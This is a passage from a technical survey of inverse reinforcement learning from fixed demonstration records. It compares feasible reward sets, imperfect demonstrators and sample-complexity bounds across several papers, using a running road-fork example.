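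The restriction affects the driver on the ramp who dislikes waiting beside a tight gap but tolerates it to reach a roomy one. The reward for that motive gives −0.2 for waiting and 0 for merging at once, so it cannot belong to the inner set if the recordings show only waiting, whereas the reward for a driver who likes to wait does belong. Similarly, when someone gives something up now for a later benefit, such as a student revising for an exam, recordings of that person alone can never guarantee that this explanation fits.

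A reward that favours whatever the expert did at each step does little more than describe the expert's behaviour, so learning it loses much of what distinguishes IRL from behavioural cloning. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that IRL from a fixed record shares the limitations of behavioural cloning.

The outcome is even worse under the every-state definition if the record misses at least one state at each step. The expert might do anything in a missing state, so a reward certainly fits only if all actions there are equally good. Two of those actions might lead to the same next state, so they must have the same reward. They might also lead to different next states, so those states must be equally valuable. Any state could be a next state, so all states must have the same value from the second step onwards. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the rewards that certainly fit are almost constant.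 After the first step, they assign one fixed amount per step to whatever the expert does and no more than that to any other action. Adding recordings of where other actions lead doesn't change this result as long as some state is still missing at each step.

These results rest on a very demanding standard of certainty. The environments consistent with the recordings include absurd ones that anyone who knows how cars move would dismiss, such as a ramp where squeezing into a tight gap puts the car on an empty road. The explanation that the driver tolerates waiting also remains in the outer set, so the recordings are not evidence against it. The results apply to a learner that knows nothing about the environment beyond the recordings, but a researcher often knows more.

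### Learning where the side road leads

Even a little knowledge of the environment can help. Lazzati and colleagues consider a learner that knows where one alternative to the expert's action leads, in a state the expert reaches. If the two actions differ in their next-state probabilities, the inner set contains a reward that is higher for the alternative than for the expert's action.

At the fork, suppose the learner finds out that the side road leads to Y. Only one environment is now consistent with what it knows, and the condition for a reward to fit becomes

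main + X ≥ side + Y.

The first reward in the table satisfies this condition, since 1 is more than 0.5, so it moves into the inner set. The side road's reward may now exceed the main road's by up to the difference in value between X and Y. The result requires the destinations to differ because, if the learner had found that the side road also leads to X, the two roads would differ only in their reward at the fork, and no reward function that gave the side road more could fit.

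The learner gains all this without asking the driver anything. A map, a simulator, or a recording of somebody else taking the side road would be enough. Roadside footage of other motorists could be useful even if they drive badly or want different things, because it still shows where their actions lead. But it helps only with actions that somebody took, so if every motorist avoids the side road, more footage of them won't show where that road leads.

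A reward that certainly fits the driver's behaviour may still not be the driver's true reward. Once the learner knows that the side road leads to Y, a liking for the main road and a wish to reach X both fit. Only the driver's behaviour in a different environment could distinguish them.

### Imperfect demonstrators whose shortfall is known

Recordings of other people are more informative about the reward if the researcher knows roughly how well those people perform. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) study an optimal expert alongside several weaker ones, such as a racing team's professionals, test drivers and young talents. For each weaker expert i, the researcher knows a bound ξᵢ on how far that expert falls short of the optimum in any state. A feasible reward must make the optimal expert's behavior optimal and keep each weaker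 expert's shortfall within its bound.

Suppose a second driver takes the side road, which turns out to lead to Y, and the researcher knows that this driver loses at most 0.2 by doing so. A fitting reward must then satisfy

0 ≤ (main + X) − (side + Y) ≤ 0.2.

The second driver's recording shows where the side road leads, so reward functions that assign more reward to the side road become possible again. The bound on the loss then excludes those that make the main road much better overall. Under the first reward function in the table, the main road is better by 0.5, so that function is excluded. If it assigned X a reward of 0.6 instead of 1, the main road would be better by only 0.1, and the function would not be excluded.

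Poiani and colleagues prove a general version using the formula for feasible rewards, in which a penalty A applies to actions the optimal expert never plays. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty on an action could be as large as 10. If a weaker expert always plays that action in some state and loses at most 0.5 overall, the penalty there is at most 0.5. If the weaker expert plays it only one time in ten, the limit rises to 5, because the action could be worse without adding much to the expert's loss. Actions that no expert plays keep the limit of 10. A weaker expert who behaves exactly like the optimal one adds no information, so the most informative weaker experts act differently and still do nearly as well.

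The learning guarantees in the paper do not apply to a fixed record, because Poiani and colleagues assume a generative model that answers each query with a next state and an action from every expert. They acknowledge that this is considerably more powerful than the usual version with one expert. Learning from several experts yields a smaller feasible set of rewards, but it takes at least as many samples as learning from one. When the weaker experts act at random, the number of samples needed can grow in proportion to 1/π_min, where π_min reflects how rarely they play their actions.

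### When no demonstrator is optimal

Kim and colleagues drop the optimal expert altogether. Each of their K demonstrators comes with a declared bound εₖ on how much the demonstrator loses from the start. The joint feasible set contains every reward under which nobody loses more than declared:

{ r : max J(π; r) − J(πₖ; r) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k }.

Here J is a discounted total, scaled to be an average over time, and each reward function is non-negative and sums to 1 over all state-action pairs.

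Adding a demonstrator can only remove rewards from this set. It removes at least one exactly when the new demonstrator's loss under some reward in the set would exceed its declared bound. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler condition that guarantees a reduction. For example, suppose the existing demonstrators have visited 40 state-action pairs between them, and the new one spends 20% of its (discounted) time on other pairs. A reward of 1/40 on each of the 40 pairs and zero elsewhere makes every existing demonstrator optimal, but gives the new one a loss of 0.2/40, or 0.005. If its declared bound is below 0.005, adding it removes that reward. The threshold is so low partly because the rewards must sum to 1.

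A smaller set is useful only if it approaches the right one. Kim and colleagues compare the joint set with the feasible set of an unobserved optimal demonstrator. They measure the error by what they call the gap, the most that this demonstrator could lose under any reward in the joint set, and prove two bounds on it.

One bound depends on how close the demonstrators come to optimal behaviour. Take any weighted mixture of them, let d be how often the mixture visits each state-action pair and d* how often the optimal demonstrator does, and let ε be the weighted average of the declared bounds. Then

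gap ≤ Σ | d(s, a) − d*(s, a) | + ε.

The other bound relies on demonstrators with different weaknesses, who together can rule out every seriously wrong reward even if none of them is nearly optimal. A reward is seriously wrong if the optimal demonstrator would lose more than δ under it. For each such reward, there must be a correct reward under which some demonstrator's actual loss is within δ of the declared bound. Replacing that correct reward with the wrong one must also increase the optimal demonstrator's advantage over this demonstrator. The wrong reward is then excluded because it pushes the demonstrator's loss over the declared bound. If these conditions hold for every seriously wrong reward, the gap is at most δ. For a positive δ, a finite number of demonstrators can be enough.

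These conditions refer to optimal behaviour that nobody has recorded, so a researcher cannot check them from the data. The declared bounds also matter. If the first reward in the table is the true one and the side road leads to Y, the second driver loses 0.5, so a declared bound of 0.2 would exclude the true reward. A bound of 2 would keep it but exclude very little else. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while monitoring performance on validation data.

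Upper bounds on losses also fail to rule out constant rewards, the oldest ambiguity. Every demonstrator has zero loss under a constant reward, so it stays in the joint set however many people the researcher adds. Kim and colleagues propose several remedies. One is to use the knowledge that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least a certain margin, which rules out constant rewards. Another is to penalise state-action pairs that no demonstrator visited, which assumes that people avoided them for a reason. A third is to choose, from the remaining rewards, the one that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy.

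They tested this last rule on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each a short cut to another square. Each simulated demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories, using only the portals it knew about. In one arrangement, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to the twentieth, which knew all 20 and so was optimal. In the other, each knew a single, different portal. They compared the rule with maximum-entropy IRL, which looks for the single reward that makes the recorded behaviour most likely. The table gives the loss of the optimal policy under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

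| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Joint feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Joint feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

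In the lower half of the table, no demonstrator knew more than one shortcut, but the joint set still yielded a reward whose optimal policy lost little. Maximum entropy hardly improved, because it fitted a reward to what the demonstrators did most often, including their mistakes.

A second test used the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B and arithmetic problems that called for up to five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. Kim and colleagues measured how often the learned model ranked a correct response above a nearly correct one. The rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. The maximum entropy method averaged 0.323, below the 0.5 that a constant reward would achieve.

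The theory behind these results assumes that the learner knows where every action leads, including actions that no demonstrator took, so the difficulty at the fork remains. For large problems, Kim and colleagues use an offline version that imposes the optimality condition only on recorded state-action pairs. If all the recordings show the main road, this version places no condition on the side road. Its constraints would then allow even the third reward in the table, under which the side road is better wherever it leads, although a baseline policy that sometimes took the side road would count against that reward. The language-model test avoids the problem because adding a word to a response always produces the same response plus that word.

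## How many recorded trajectories the guarantees need

Real records are finite, so a learner's estimates contain sampling error even where the record has no gaps. The usual remedy in offline reinforcement learning is pessimism, which lowers an estimate more when less data support it. Zhao and colleagues apply pessimism to individual rewards, while Lazzati and colleagues apply it to whole sets of rewards. The two approaches give different guarantees and require different recordings.

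### Lowering rewards where the record is thin

Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP), an algorithm by Zhao and colleagues, is the offline stage of their exploring learner, RLE. On its own, RLP takes K recorded trajectories of a behaviour policy, with feedback from the expert at every step.

1. For each state, action and step, count the visits n and estimate each transition probability as the fraction of visits that led to that next state.
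2. Treat an action as one the expert plays if the feedback shows it at least once in that state and step.
3. Compute a penalty b, which is roughly C · ( √(log N · variance / n) + H · log N / n ) and never more than C · H. The variance is that of V across the recorded next states, log N again measures how varied the choices of V are, and C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.
4. For any V and A, output the reward V − P̂V − A · 1{the feedback never shows a} − b, where P̂V is the average of V under the estimated transitions.

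The output is a rule that turns any V and A into a reward, so it covers every candidate reward at once. Suppose 400 recorded trips pass the fork, with 396 taking the main road and 4 the side road. If outcomes vary equally on both roads, the square-root part of the penalty is about ten times as large for the side road as for the main road.

Zhao and colleagues choose the penalty so that, with high probability, it is at least as large as the estimation error. When it is, the estimated reward never exceeds the true reward for the same V and A. The bound still holds if the estimate overlooks one of the expert's actions, because it then subtracts an A that the true formula leaves out, which lowers the estimate further.

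### Why an underestimate is safe to plan with

A planner picks the route with the highest total estimated reward, so it favors routes whose rewards are overestimated. Suppose the reward is 0 for taking the main road, 0.5 for taking the side road and 1 for reaching X. The main road leads to X and the side road leads to Y, which is worth 0, so the main road earns 1 in total and the side road earns 0.5. If the learner overestimates the side road's reward by 0.6, the planner takes the side road and loses 0.5, but an underestimate of the same size loses nothing because the planner stays on the main road.

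Underestimating the main road could still do harm, so the learner also needs an accurate estimate for at least one good policy. Call this the evaluated policy, and suppose that its total under the estimated reward is within ε of its total under the true one. Then, for the route that the planner picks,

true total of the planned route ≥ its estimated total ≥ estimated total of the evaluated policy ≥ true total of the evaluated policy − ε.

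The first inequality holds because no estimated reward exceeds the true one. The second holds because the planner chose the route with the highest estimate, and the last is the accuracy assumption. If the evaluated policy is optimal, the planned route falls at most ε short of the optimum. Zhao and colleagues prove a version in which both the evaluated policy and the planner may be slightly suboptimal.

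The argument applies to planning in the environment where the recordings were made. A separate theorem covers using the learned reward in another environment, but only if the two environments meet a similarity condition much like coverage.

### Measuring coverage at the fork

The number of trajectories RLP needs depends on how well the behaviour policy covers the evaluated one. Zhao and colleagues measure this with a concentrability coefficient,

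C* = (1/HS) · Σ d_eval(s, a) / d_b(s, a),

where d_eval and d_b are the probabilities that the evaluated policy and the behaviour policy visit a state-action pair at a given step. The sum runs over all states, actions and steps, and 0/0 counts as 0.

The fork example has three states (the fork, X and Y) and two steps, so HS = 6. Suppose the side road leads to Y, where only one action is available. Suppose also that the behaviour policy takes the side road once in 100 trips, while the evaluated policy always takes it.

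- At the first step, the evaluated policy takes the side road with probability 1 and the behaviour policy with probability 0.01, a ratio of 100.
- At the second step, they are at Y with the same two probabilities, so the ratio is again 100.
- The evaluated policy never takes the main road or reaches X, so those terms are 0.

C* is therefore 200/6, or about 33. If the evaluated policy always takes the main road instead, both ratios are 1/0.99 and C* is about 0.34. So the same recordings can be much better evidence about one policy than about another.

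If the behaviour policy never takes the side road, the ratio is 1/0 and C* is infinite. More recordings from that policy would not help. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly reports that in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the reward is known, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the behaviour policy's own if the coefficient is infinite. The survey's coefficient is stricter because it uses the largest ratio, 100 in the example, instead of the average.

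A researcher cannot determine C* with certainty from a finite record. A behaviour policy that takes the side road on 1% of trips has a 37% chance of not taking it in a record of 100 trips. That record would look just like one from a policy that never takes the side road.

### What RLP's bounds come to

RLP estimates the reward to within ε along the evaluated policy's path, for every V and A at once, after a number of trajectories of order

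H⁴SC* · log N/ε² + H²SC*/(Δε).

As in RLE's bound, the second term depends on Δ, the probability of the expert's rarest action, and disappears with yes-or-no feedback. Zhao and colleagues also prove that, when V is unrestricted, any algorithm needs at least about

H²SC* · min(S, A)/ε²

trajectories in the worst case. The bounds agree on S, C* and ε when there are at least as many actions as states, but they differ by a factor of H².

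C* is an average over HS terms, so adding irrelevant states lowers it. The bound cancels this effect by multiplying C* by S. At the fork, SC* is 100 for the side-road policy and about 1 for the main-road policy. With ε = 0.1 and log N taken as 3, the main term is about 480,000 trips for the side road and 5,000 for the main road, ignoring constants.

A simpler case is a record that contains only the expert's own trajectories, where the evaluated policy is also the expert's. Then C* is 1, and if the rewards stay between −1 and 1, the main term improves to

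H³S · log N/ε².

This version doesn't need a minimum probability Δ because it averages over the expert's visits, so an action the expert rarely plays has little effect. In the simulator theory, a rare action counts as much as a common one.

In the earlier example with 100 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, taking log N as S gives an expert-only bound of about a billion trajectories. A camera on a ramp with 10,000 merges a day would need more than 270 years to record that many, and the drivers would all have to follow the same policy. The general bound with C* = 1 is ten times larger, while the lower bound is 5 million. These figures show orders of growth, and the gap between them leaves the real requirement uncertain.

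Much of the billion comes from allowing V to be anything. If the researcher considers only 1,000 candidate pairs of V and A, log N falls from 100 to about 7 and the main term falls to 70 million. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning avoids the log N factor because it has only one reward. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) gives its best possible rate as SC/((1 − γ)³ε²), where γ is the discount factor, 1/(1 − γ) acts as the horizon and C is a variant of the concentrability coefficient. RLP's expert-only bound has the same form multiplied by log N. Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is "no harder than standard RL" in this setting, which is fair if the set of candidates is small, but with unrestricted V the extra factor is as large as the number of states.

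The expert-only guarantee also measures error only where the expert goes. Elsewhere it ensures only that the estimated reward is not too high, and a very low reward would satisfy that. If all the recordings show the main road, the side road keeps its full penalty however many such trips the researcher adds. A planner using the estimated reward can do about as well as the driver on the main road, but behavioural cloning aims at the same result. The guarantee does not ensure that the reward would lead to sensible choices if the main road closed.

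### Expert labels that ordinary recordings lack

RLP's general theorem allows the behaviour policy to be anybody's, but it requires feedback from the expert on every recorded state. Each entry in the dataset contains the state, the action somebody took there, and the expert's feedback, which is either the action the expert would have taken or an answer to whether the expert might take the recorded one.

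Ordinary logs contain no such feedback. With 100 trips of ten steps each, the expert would have to provide up to 1,000 labels. If the expert is deterministic, the number of distinct labels stops growing once further recordings cover nothing new. Some of those labels would still concern situations the expert has never been in, such as a narrow gap that a careful driver avoids. Getting the labels requires an expert oracle, limited to recorded states, that someone queries after the recording is over.

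The requirement does not apply when the behaviour policy is the expert's own, because each recorded action is already the expert's label for that state. A researcher with separate recordings of an expert and of other drivers could also use the expert's actions to label the states that both visited, at least if the expert is deterministic. The remaining states would have no labels.

RLP's formula suggests that in those states, where no expert action is recorded, every action would lose its full A. The estimate would still not exceed the true reward, but it could be far too low for any policy that passes through unlabelled states. Missing labels would therefore weaken the accuracy guarantee more than the safety property, though the accuracy guarantee could still hold for the expert's own policy.

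### Estimating the inner and outer sets

Lazzati and colleagues need no labels because they use the looser definition of a fitting reward, which ignores how the expert would act in states the expert never reaches. They give their algorithms two sets of trajectories, one from a deterministic expert and one from a behaviour policy, and assume that the behaviour policy sometimes takes the expert's action in each state the expert reaches.

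IRLO (Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data) lists the states in the expert's recordings and the action taken in each. From the other recordings, it lists the state-action pairs that occur and estimates which states they lead to. It then treats these estimates as exact and computes the inner set of rewards that certainly fit and the outer set of rewards that might.

The number of behaviour trajectories it needs is at most of order

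H³Z · log(1/δ) · (log(1/δ) + S_b)/ε²,

plus a term for seeing every pair at least once. Z is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the behaviour policy covers, at most SAH, and S_b is the largest number of states it visits at any one step. Here ε limits the average difference between rewards over the behaviour policy's visits, plus the largest difference outside the record, after scaling by the size of the rewards. It therefore isn't comparable with RLP's ε. If the researcher wants the largest error at any recorded pair to be small, the bound grows with 1/ρ instead of Z, where ρ is the probability of the rarest pair.

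IRLO treats its estimates as exact, so it can misclassify a reward. Suppose the side road leads to X half the time and to Y otherwise, but in ten recorded trips it leads to X only four times. Let X be worth 1, Y and the main road each be worth 0, and the side road be worth s. The main road earns 1 in total and the side road earns s + 0.5 on average, so the reward fits if s is at most 0.5. IRLO's estimate raises that limit to 0.6, so it wrongly accepts a reward with s = 0.55 as certain to fit.

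PIRLO, the pessimistic version, considers every set of transition probabilities close enough to the estimate. If the data allow the chance of reaching X to be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7, PIRLO puts a reward in the inner set only if s is at most 0.3, and in the outer set if s is at most 0.9. The reward with s = 0.55 is then undecided. With probability at least 1 − δ,

estimated inner set ⊆ true feasible set ⊆ estimated outer set,

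whatever the amount of data. Lazzati and colleagues call this property inclusion monotonicity. A user can take any proposed reward and find out whether it fits, does not fit or remains undecided. An empty inner set and an outer set containing every reward would satisfy the property trivially, so the algorithm must also come within ε of the sets that unlimited recordings would give.

To keep the computation manageable, PIRLO compares the worst case for the expert's action with the best case for each alternative, even if no single environment could produce both. This makes the inner set smaller and the outer set larger than necessary, but the true set still contains the inner set and lies within the outer one.

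The nesting has a price. PIRLO's bound contains everything in IRLO's and adds a term of order

H⁶ · log(1/δ) · (log(1/δ) + S_b)/(ρ_E ε²),

where ρ_E is the smallest probability with which the behaviour policy visits a pair that the expert uses. In the running example, suppose the behaviour policy visits all 500 state-action pairs equally often at each step. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, IRLO's main term is about 150 billion trajectories and PIRLO's additional term about 15 trillion, a factor of H² more. Both are upper bounds, and Lazzati and colleagues leave lower bounds to future work, so nobody can tell from these theorems how much of the difference is unavoidable.

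Researchers can reduce the number of trajectories they need by treating every state-action pair below a chosen frequency as unrecorded. The number then depends on that threshold instead of on the rarest pair. In exchange, the inner set shrinks and the outer set grows. The threshold must be low enough to keep the actions the expert uses.

### The rarest state the expert enters

IRLO and PIRLO need far fewer trajectories from the expert than from the behaviour policy, and the number does not depend on ε. The expert's recordings only have to show every state that the expert ever enters, with the action taken there. If the rarest of these has probability ρ, the requirement is of order

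log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − ρ)).

This is the earlier formula for the number of answers needed from a random expert, with ρ in place of Δ. The middle column below shows its results for δ = 0.05. The last column shows how many trajectories keep the chance of missing any of 1,000 combinations of state and step to at most 0.05, if each combination is at least as common as the rate shown.

| How often the expert enters the state | Trajectories to see that state | Trajectories to see all 1,000 |
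|---|---|---|
| 1 trip in 100 | 300 | 990 |
| 1 trip in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9,900 |
| 1 trip in 10,000 | 30,000 | 99,000 |

A driver might meet an ambulance on the ramp once in 10,000 merges. The looser definition still requires the driver's response to be optimal in that state, so if the recordings don't include it, the learner may accept rewards that the response would rule out. The researcher usually doesn't know ρ, because the states that determine it are the ones most likely to be missing from the recordings.

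These counts assume that the recordings come from one expert with one policy. A driver who merges twice a day would need 41 years to record 30,000 trajectories. Pooling recordings from many drivers would be quicker, but those drivers may want different things.

The expert's trajectories alone can also serve as the behaviour data. The number of states and steps the expert visits then replaces Z in IRLO's main term, so the term no longer depends on the number of actions. The drawback is that a reward certainly fits only if it scores the expert's action at least as high as any alternative at every step.

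### Which target suits a fixed record

Zhao and colleagues keep the stricter, every-state definition as RLP's target. Lazzati and colleagues consider this target unrealistic unless the data cover everything. They also point out that RLP's rewards may make the expert only nearly optimal, and even that requires the behaviour policy to be close enough to the expert's. A reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others, however, always makes the expert exactly optimal.

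The fork example supports the objection. Suppose the driver always takes the main road, but 396 of the 400 recorded motorists take the side road. RLP then penalises the main road more heavily, and the penalty may be large enough to make the side road look better, in which case the inferred reward would not fit the driver's own behaviour.

However, the reward of 0 and −1 only describes what the expert did. RLP's guarantee concerns how well a planner will do, which may matter more to someone building a robot than whether a reward belongs exactly to a set. RLP also has a lower bound and allows the expert to act at random, whereas IRLO and PIRLO assume a deterministic expert. Lazzati and colleagues note that RLP's lower bound is not tight because it does not depend on δ, but they give no lower bound of their own.

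For recordings without labels, the inner and outer sets are the more natural thing to estimate. They show what information is missing, and the estimates approach them as data accumulate. RLP is better suited to labelled data, or to planning in the same environment when the recordings are close to a good policy.

RLP also has a practical drawback, which Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback*. Its penalties are non-linear, so the estimated rewards form a non-convex set, from which it can be hard to select a particular reward. Their method uses only the expert's trajectories and describes the estimated rewards by linear constraints. Given suitable coverage, the expert loses at most about √(SA/N) under every reward in the set, where N is now the number of trajectories. Reducing this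 bound to 0.1 in the running example takes about 50,000 trajectories, ignoring constants and the discount factor.

The figure is much smaller than RLP's partly because the guarantee is weaker. It ensures that every estimated reward nearly fits, which is also true of a reward of zero everywhere. Later work by Kim and colleagues on imperfect demonstrators uses similar constraints, but its recovery theorems assume the demonstrators' visit frequencies are known, so they don't give a required number of trajectories.

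### Grading rewards instead of sorting them

In *Reward Compatibility* (2025), Lazzati and colleagues extend their measure of the expert's loss under a given reward to fixed records. The learner cannot always estimate this loss, because it depends on the best total reward available, which may depend on actions missing from the record. They prove this with two environments, much like the two versions of the fork, where the same reward gives the expert a loss of 0 in one and 1 in the other.

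They therefore report the smallest and largest loss over all environments consistent with the recorded data. The table shows both losses for the four rewards considered earlier, when every recorded trip takes the main road.

| Main road | Side road | X | Y | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
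| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The outer set excludes the reward in the third row, under which the driver loses at most 0.5, but includes the reward in the fourth row, under which the driver might lose 0.8. A researcher who can accept small losses may prefer the graded answer, which also gives less weight to states the expert rarely enters. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and a trip has ten steps, a mistake in a state that the expert enters once in 10,000 trips changes the expected loss by at most 0.002.

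The algorithm for this problem, CATY-OFF-IRL, also works for an expert whose loss lies in a known range. To learn the transitions, it needs a number of behaviour trajectories of order

H⁴ · log(1/δ) · (S + log(1/δ))/(ε² d_min),

where d_min reflects how well the record covers the environment. This is nearly the same rate as IRLO's bound for the largest error at any recorded pair. Grading makes the answer less sensitive to what the expert rarely does, but the learner still needs many recordings to find out where other people's rare actions lead.

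## What returns when demonstrations are fixed but the environment can be simulated

An airline with a retired captain's landing logs and a flight simulator has an environment oracle but no expert oracle: it can try any manoeuvre from any position, but it cannot ask the captain anything. In the fork example, if each road always leads to the same place, one simulated drive down the side road shows that it ends at Y, which the recordings did not show. The driver's losses under the four rewards considered earlier are then exactly 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.8, whereas the recordings alone gave ranges. A learner with unlimited recordings and a simulator could determine the looser feasible set completely.

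Researchers cannot learn from the simulator what the captain would have done in positions missing from the logs, so they still cannot recover the stricter, every-state set. Finite logs also miss some rare positions that the captain did enter, and the looser set can depend on every one of them. Researchers who assume this form of access have therefore mostly pursued other goals. They score how well a proposed reward fits, or look for a single reward that either makes the expert's performance nearly optimal or reproduces the expert's trajectories.

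### Scoring a reward by what the expert would lose

Reward compatibility, the graded measure that Lazzati and colleagues propose, has a short definition:

loss(r) = J*(r) − J(πᴱ; r),

where J*(r) is the largest expected total that any policy can collect under the reward r, and J(πᴱ; r) is what the expert collects. The feasible set contains the rewards with a loss of exactly 0. Their example is a person who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup and chooses the muffin. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup gives a loss of 0.01. Lowering the muffin's reward to 0 raises the loss to 1. The feasible set excludes both rewards, although one is almost right and the other badly wrong.

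The loss is also not subject to the theorem that any learner needs at least S answers from the expert. In the one-step example behind that theorem, where action 1 gives reward θ and action 2 gives 0, a learner can compute the loss from the fraction of episodes in which the expert plays action 1. By a standard bound on averages, 185 recorded episodes are enough to estimate that fraction to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and therefore the loss to within 0.1 for every θ between −1 and 1, regardless of the number of states.

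CATY-IRL, the algorithm that Lazzati and colleagues build on this measure, estimates the two terms separately. It estimates the expert's total by averaging the total reward across the recorded trajectories, which requires no knowledge of the environment. It estimates the best possible total by exploring the environment before receiving any reward function, then planning with each one it receives. It explores by running episodes from the starting state, so it doesn't need a simulator that accepts any state and action.

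Exploration takes a number of episodes of order

H³SA · (S + log(1/δ))/ε²

in an ordinary finite problem, or about 5 billion in the running example with 100 states, 5 actions and 10 steps. If rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, the order becomes H⁵d · (d + log(1/δ))/ε². With ten features that is about 1.3 billion, however many states there are. These are simulated episodes, which cost computing time but none of the expert's.

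A user chooses a threshold Δ, and CATY-IRL checks whether a reward's loss is below it. Each loss estimate may be off by ε, so the user has to decide which mistakes to avoid. Accepting rewards with estimated losses up to Δ + ε keeps every reward that qualifies, along with some whose true loss is as high as Δ + 2ε. Accepting only those with estimated losses up to Δ − ε excludes every reward that fails, but may also reject some that qualify.

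The score is less informative about what the expert wants. Swapping the rewards for cake and soup in the first muffin example leaves the loss at 0.01, but a planner would then choose soup instead of cake. Lazzati and colleagues defend this result by arguing that the demonstrations show only the muffin, so they give no information about how the person ranks the other two. A constant reward still has a loss of 0. The measure is therefore better suited to checking a proposed reward than to finding one.

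### One cost function for a continuous world

Speeds and distances on a real ramp are continuous, so no learner can list the states. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) covers this case. The learner has a finite set of expert trajectories and can query an environment oracle, but it can't ask the expert anything further. It infers a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed.

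Their method rests on a quantity that plays the same role as the penalty A in the formula for feasible rewards. For a cost c and a function u that estimates the lowest future cost from each state, the excess cost of an action is

A(x, a) = c(x, a) + γ E[u(x′)] − u(x),

where x′ is the next state and γ the discount factor. If A is never negative and the expert's actions always have an excess of 0, the expert is optimal. Kamoutsi and colleagues relax both conditions by ε. The excess may fall to −ε anywhere, and its discounted total along the expert's path may be as high as ε.

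It follows that the expert is nearly optimal. When the excesses along a path are added up with discounting, the u terms cancel except at the start, so any policy's total cost equals the average of u at the start plus its total excess. The expert's total excess is at most ε. Nobody else's can be lower than −ε/(1 − γ), because the discounted steps add up to 1/(1 − γ). The expert's cost is therefore at most

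ε + ε/(1 − γ) = ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ)

above the best possible, which is 11ε when γ is 0.9.

To find c and u, the learner writes each as a weighted sum of known features and proceeds as follows.

1. Draw N state-action pairs at random and call the simulator k times for each, to estimate the average of u over next states.
2. Estimate the expert's total for each cost feature from m recorded trajectories, and the average of u at the start from a sample of starting states.
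3. Solve a linear program for the weights that make ε as small as possible while satisfying the conditions at the sampled pairs.

The required number of expert demonstrations, m, grows roughly in proportion to the number of cost features and to 1/ε², and does not depend on how many dimensions the states have. The number of sampled pairs, N, grows roughly as 1/ε raised to the number of state and action dimensions, because the pairs must come close to every point where the conditions could fail. Ignoring constants, ε = 0.1 means 100 pairs in two dimensions and 10 billion in ten. Kamoutsi and colleagues tested the method on a control problem with one state dimension and one action dimension, where it needed far fewer samples than the theorem requires.

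To exclude constant costs, they also require the excess cost, summed over all states and actions, to equal 1. A constant cost makes every action equally good, so its excess is 0 everywhere and cannot sum to 1. The answer can still be uninformative. For example, a cost that is zero except in some region the expert never enters can meet the requirement, but we learn from it only that the expert stays out of that region.

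### When the frequency of a choice carries information

So far a reward has had to make the expert's actions optimal or nearly so, and how often the expert chose each action has mattered little. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead compare the expert with a decision-maker who maximises reward plus β times entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the choices are. The best policy for this combined goal plays every action with some probability:

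π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/β ),

where Q and V now include the entropy bonus. Better actions are more likely, and β sets how strongly. A driver who takes the main road on 90% of trips then reveals how much better the main road is for that driver, as well as that it is better.

Their learner minimises what they call the min-max loss. For a given reward, this is the highest achievable total of reward and entropy bonus, minus the average reward along the recorded trajectories. It closely resembles the loss in reward compatibility, but the entropy bonus removes the oldest ambiguity, which is that a constant reward fits any expert. With the bonus, the best policy under a constant reward chooses actions at random, so a constant reward fits only an expert who does the same.

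Suppose the fork is the only decision, β is 1, and θ is the main road's total reward minus the side road's. The min-max loss is then log(1 + e^θ) − 0.9θ.

| θ | Share of trips on the main road that θ predicts | Min-max loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.413 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.325 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.507 |

The loss is lowest where the prediction matches the driver's behaviour. That behaviour determines only the ratio θ/β, so the estimate of θ depends on the β the researcher chooses. With β = 0.5, the same trips would give θ = 1.1. If the driver took the main road on every trip, the loss would keep falling as θ grew, so the estimate would end up at whatever limit the researcher had placed on θ.

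### An error that shrinks as 1/n

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove their main guarantee for rewards that are linear in d known features. The learner must also know the environment well enough to compute the best total for any weights, since the theorem counts only expert trajectories and allows for no error from simulation. Finally, the reward must be identifiable, meaning that no two sets of weights produce the same behaviour. Once the number of trajectories n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

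weighted squared error of θ ≤ constant × ( d* · log(1/δ)/n + a term of order 1/n² ).

θ is the vector of feature weights, and d* is an "effective dimension". If transitions are deterministic and the expert behaves as the model assumes, d* equals βd. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that, in this case, no estimator can improve on βd/n by more than logarithmic factors. The guarantee does not require the expert to fit the model. If no reward in the class reproduces the expert's behaviour, the learner approaches the reward that comes closest to doing so.

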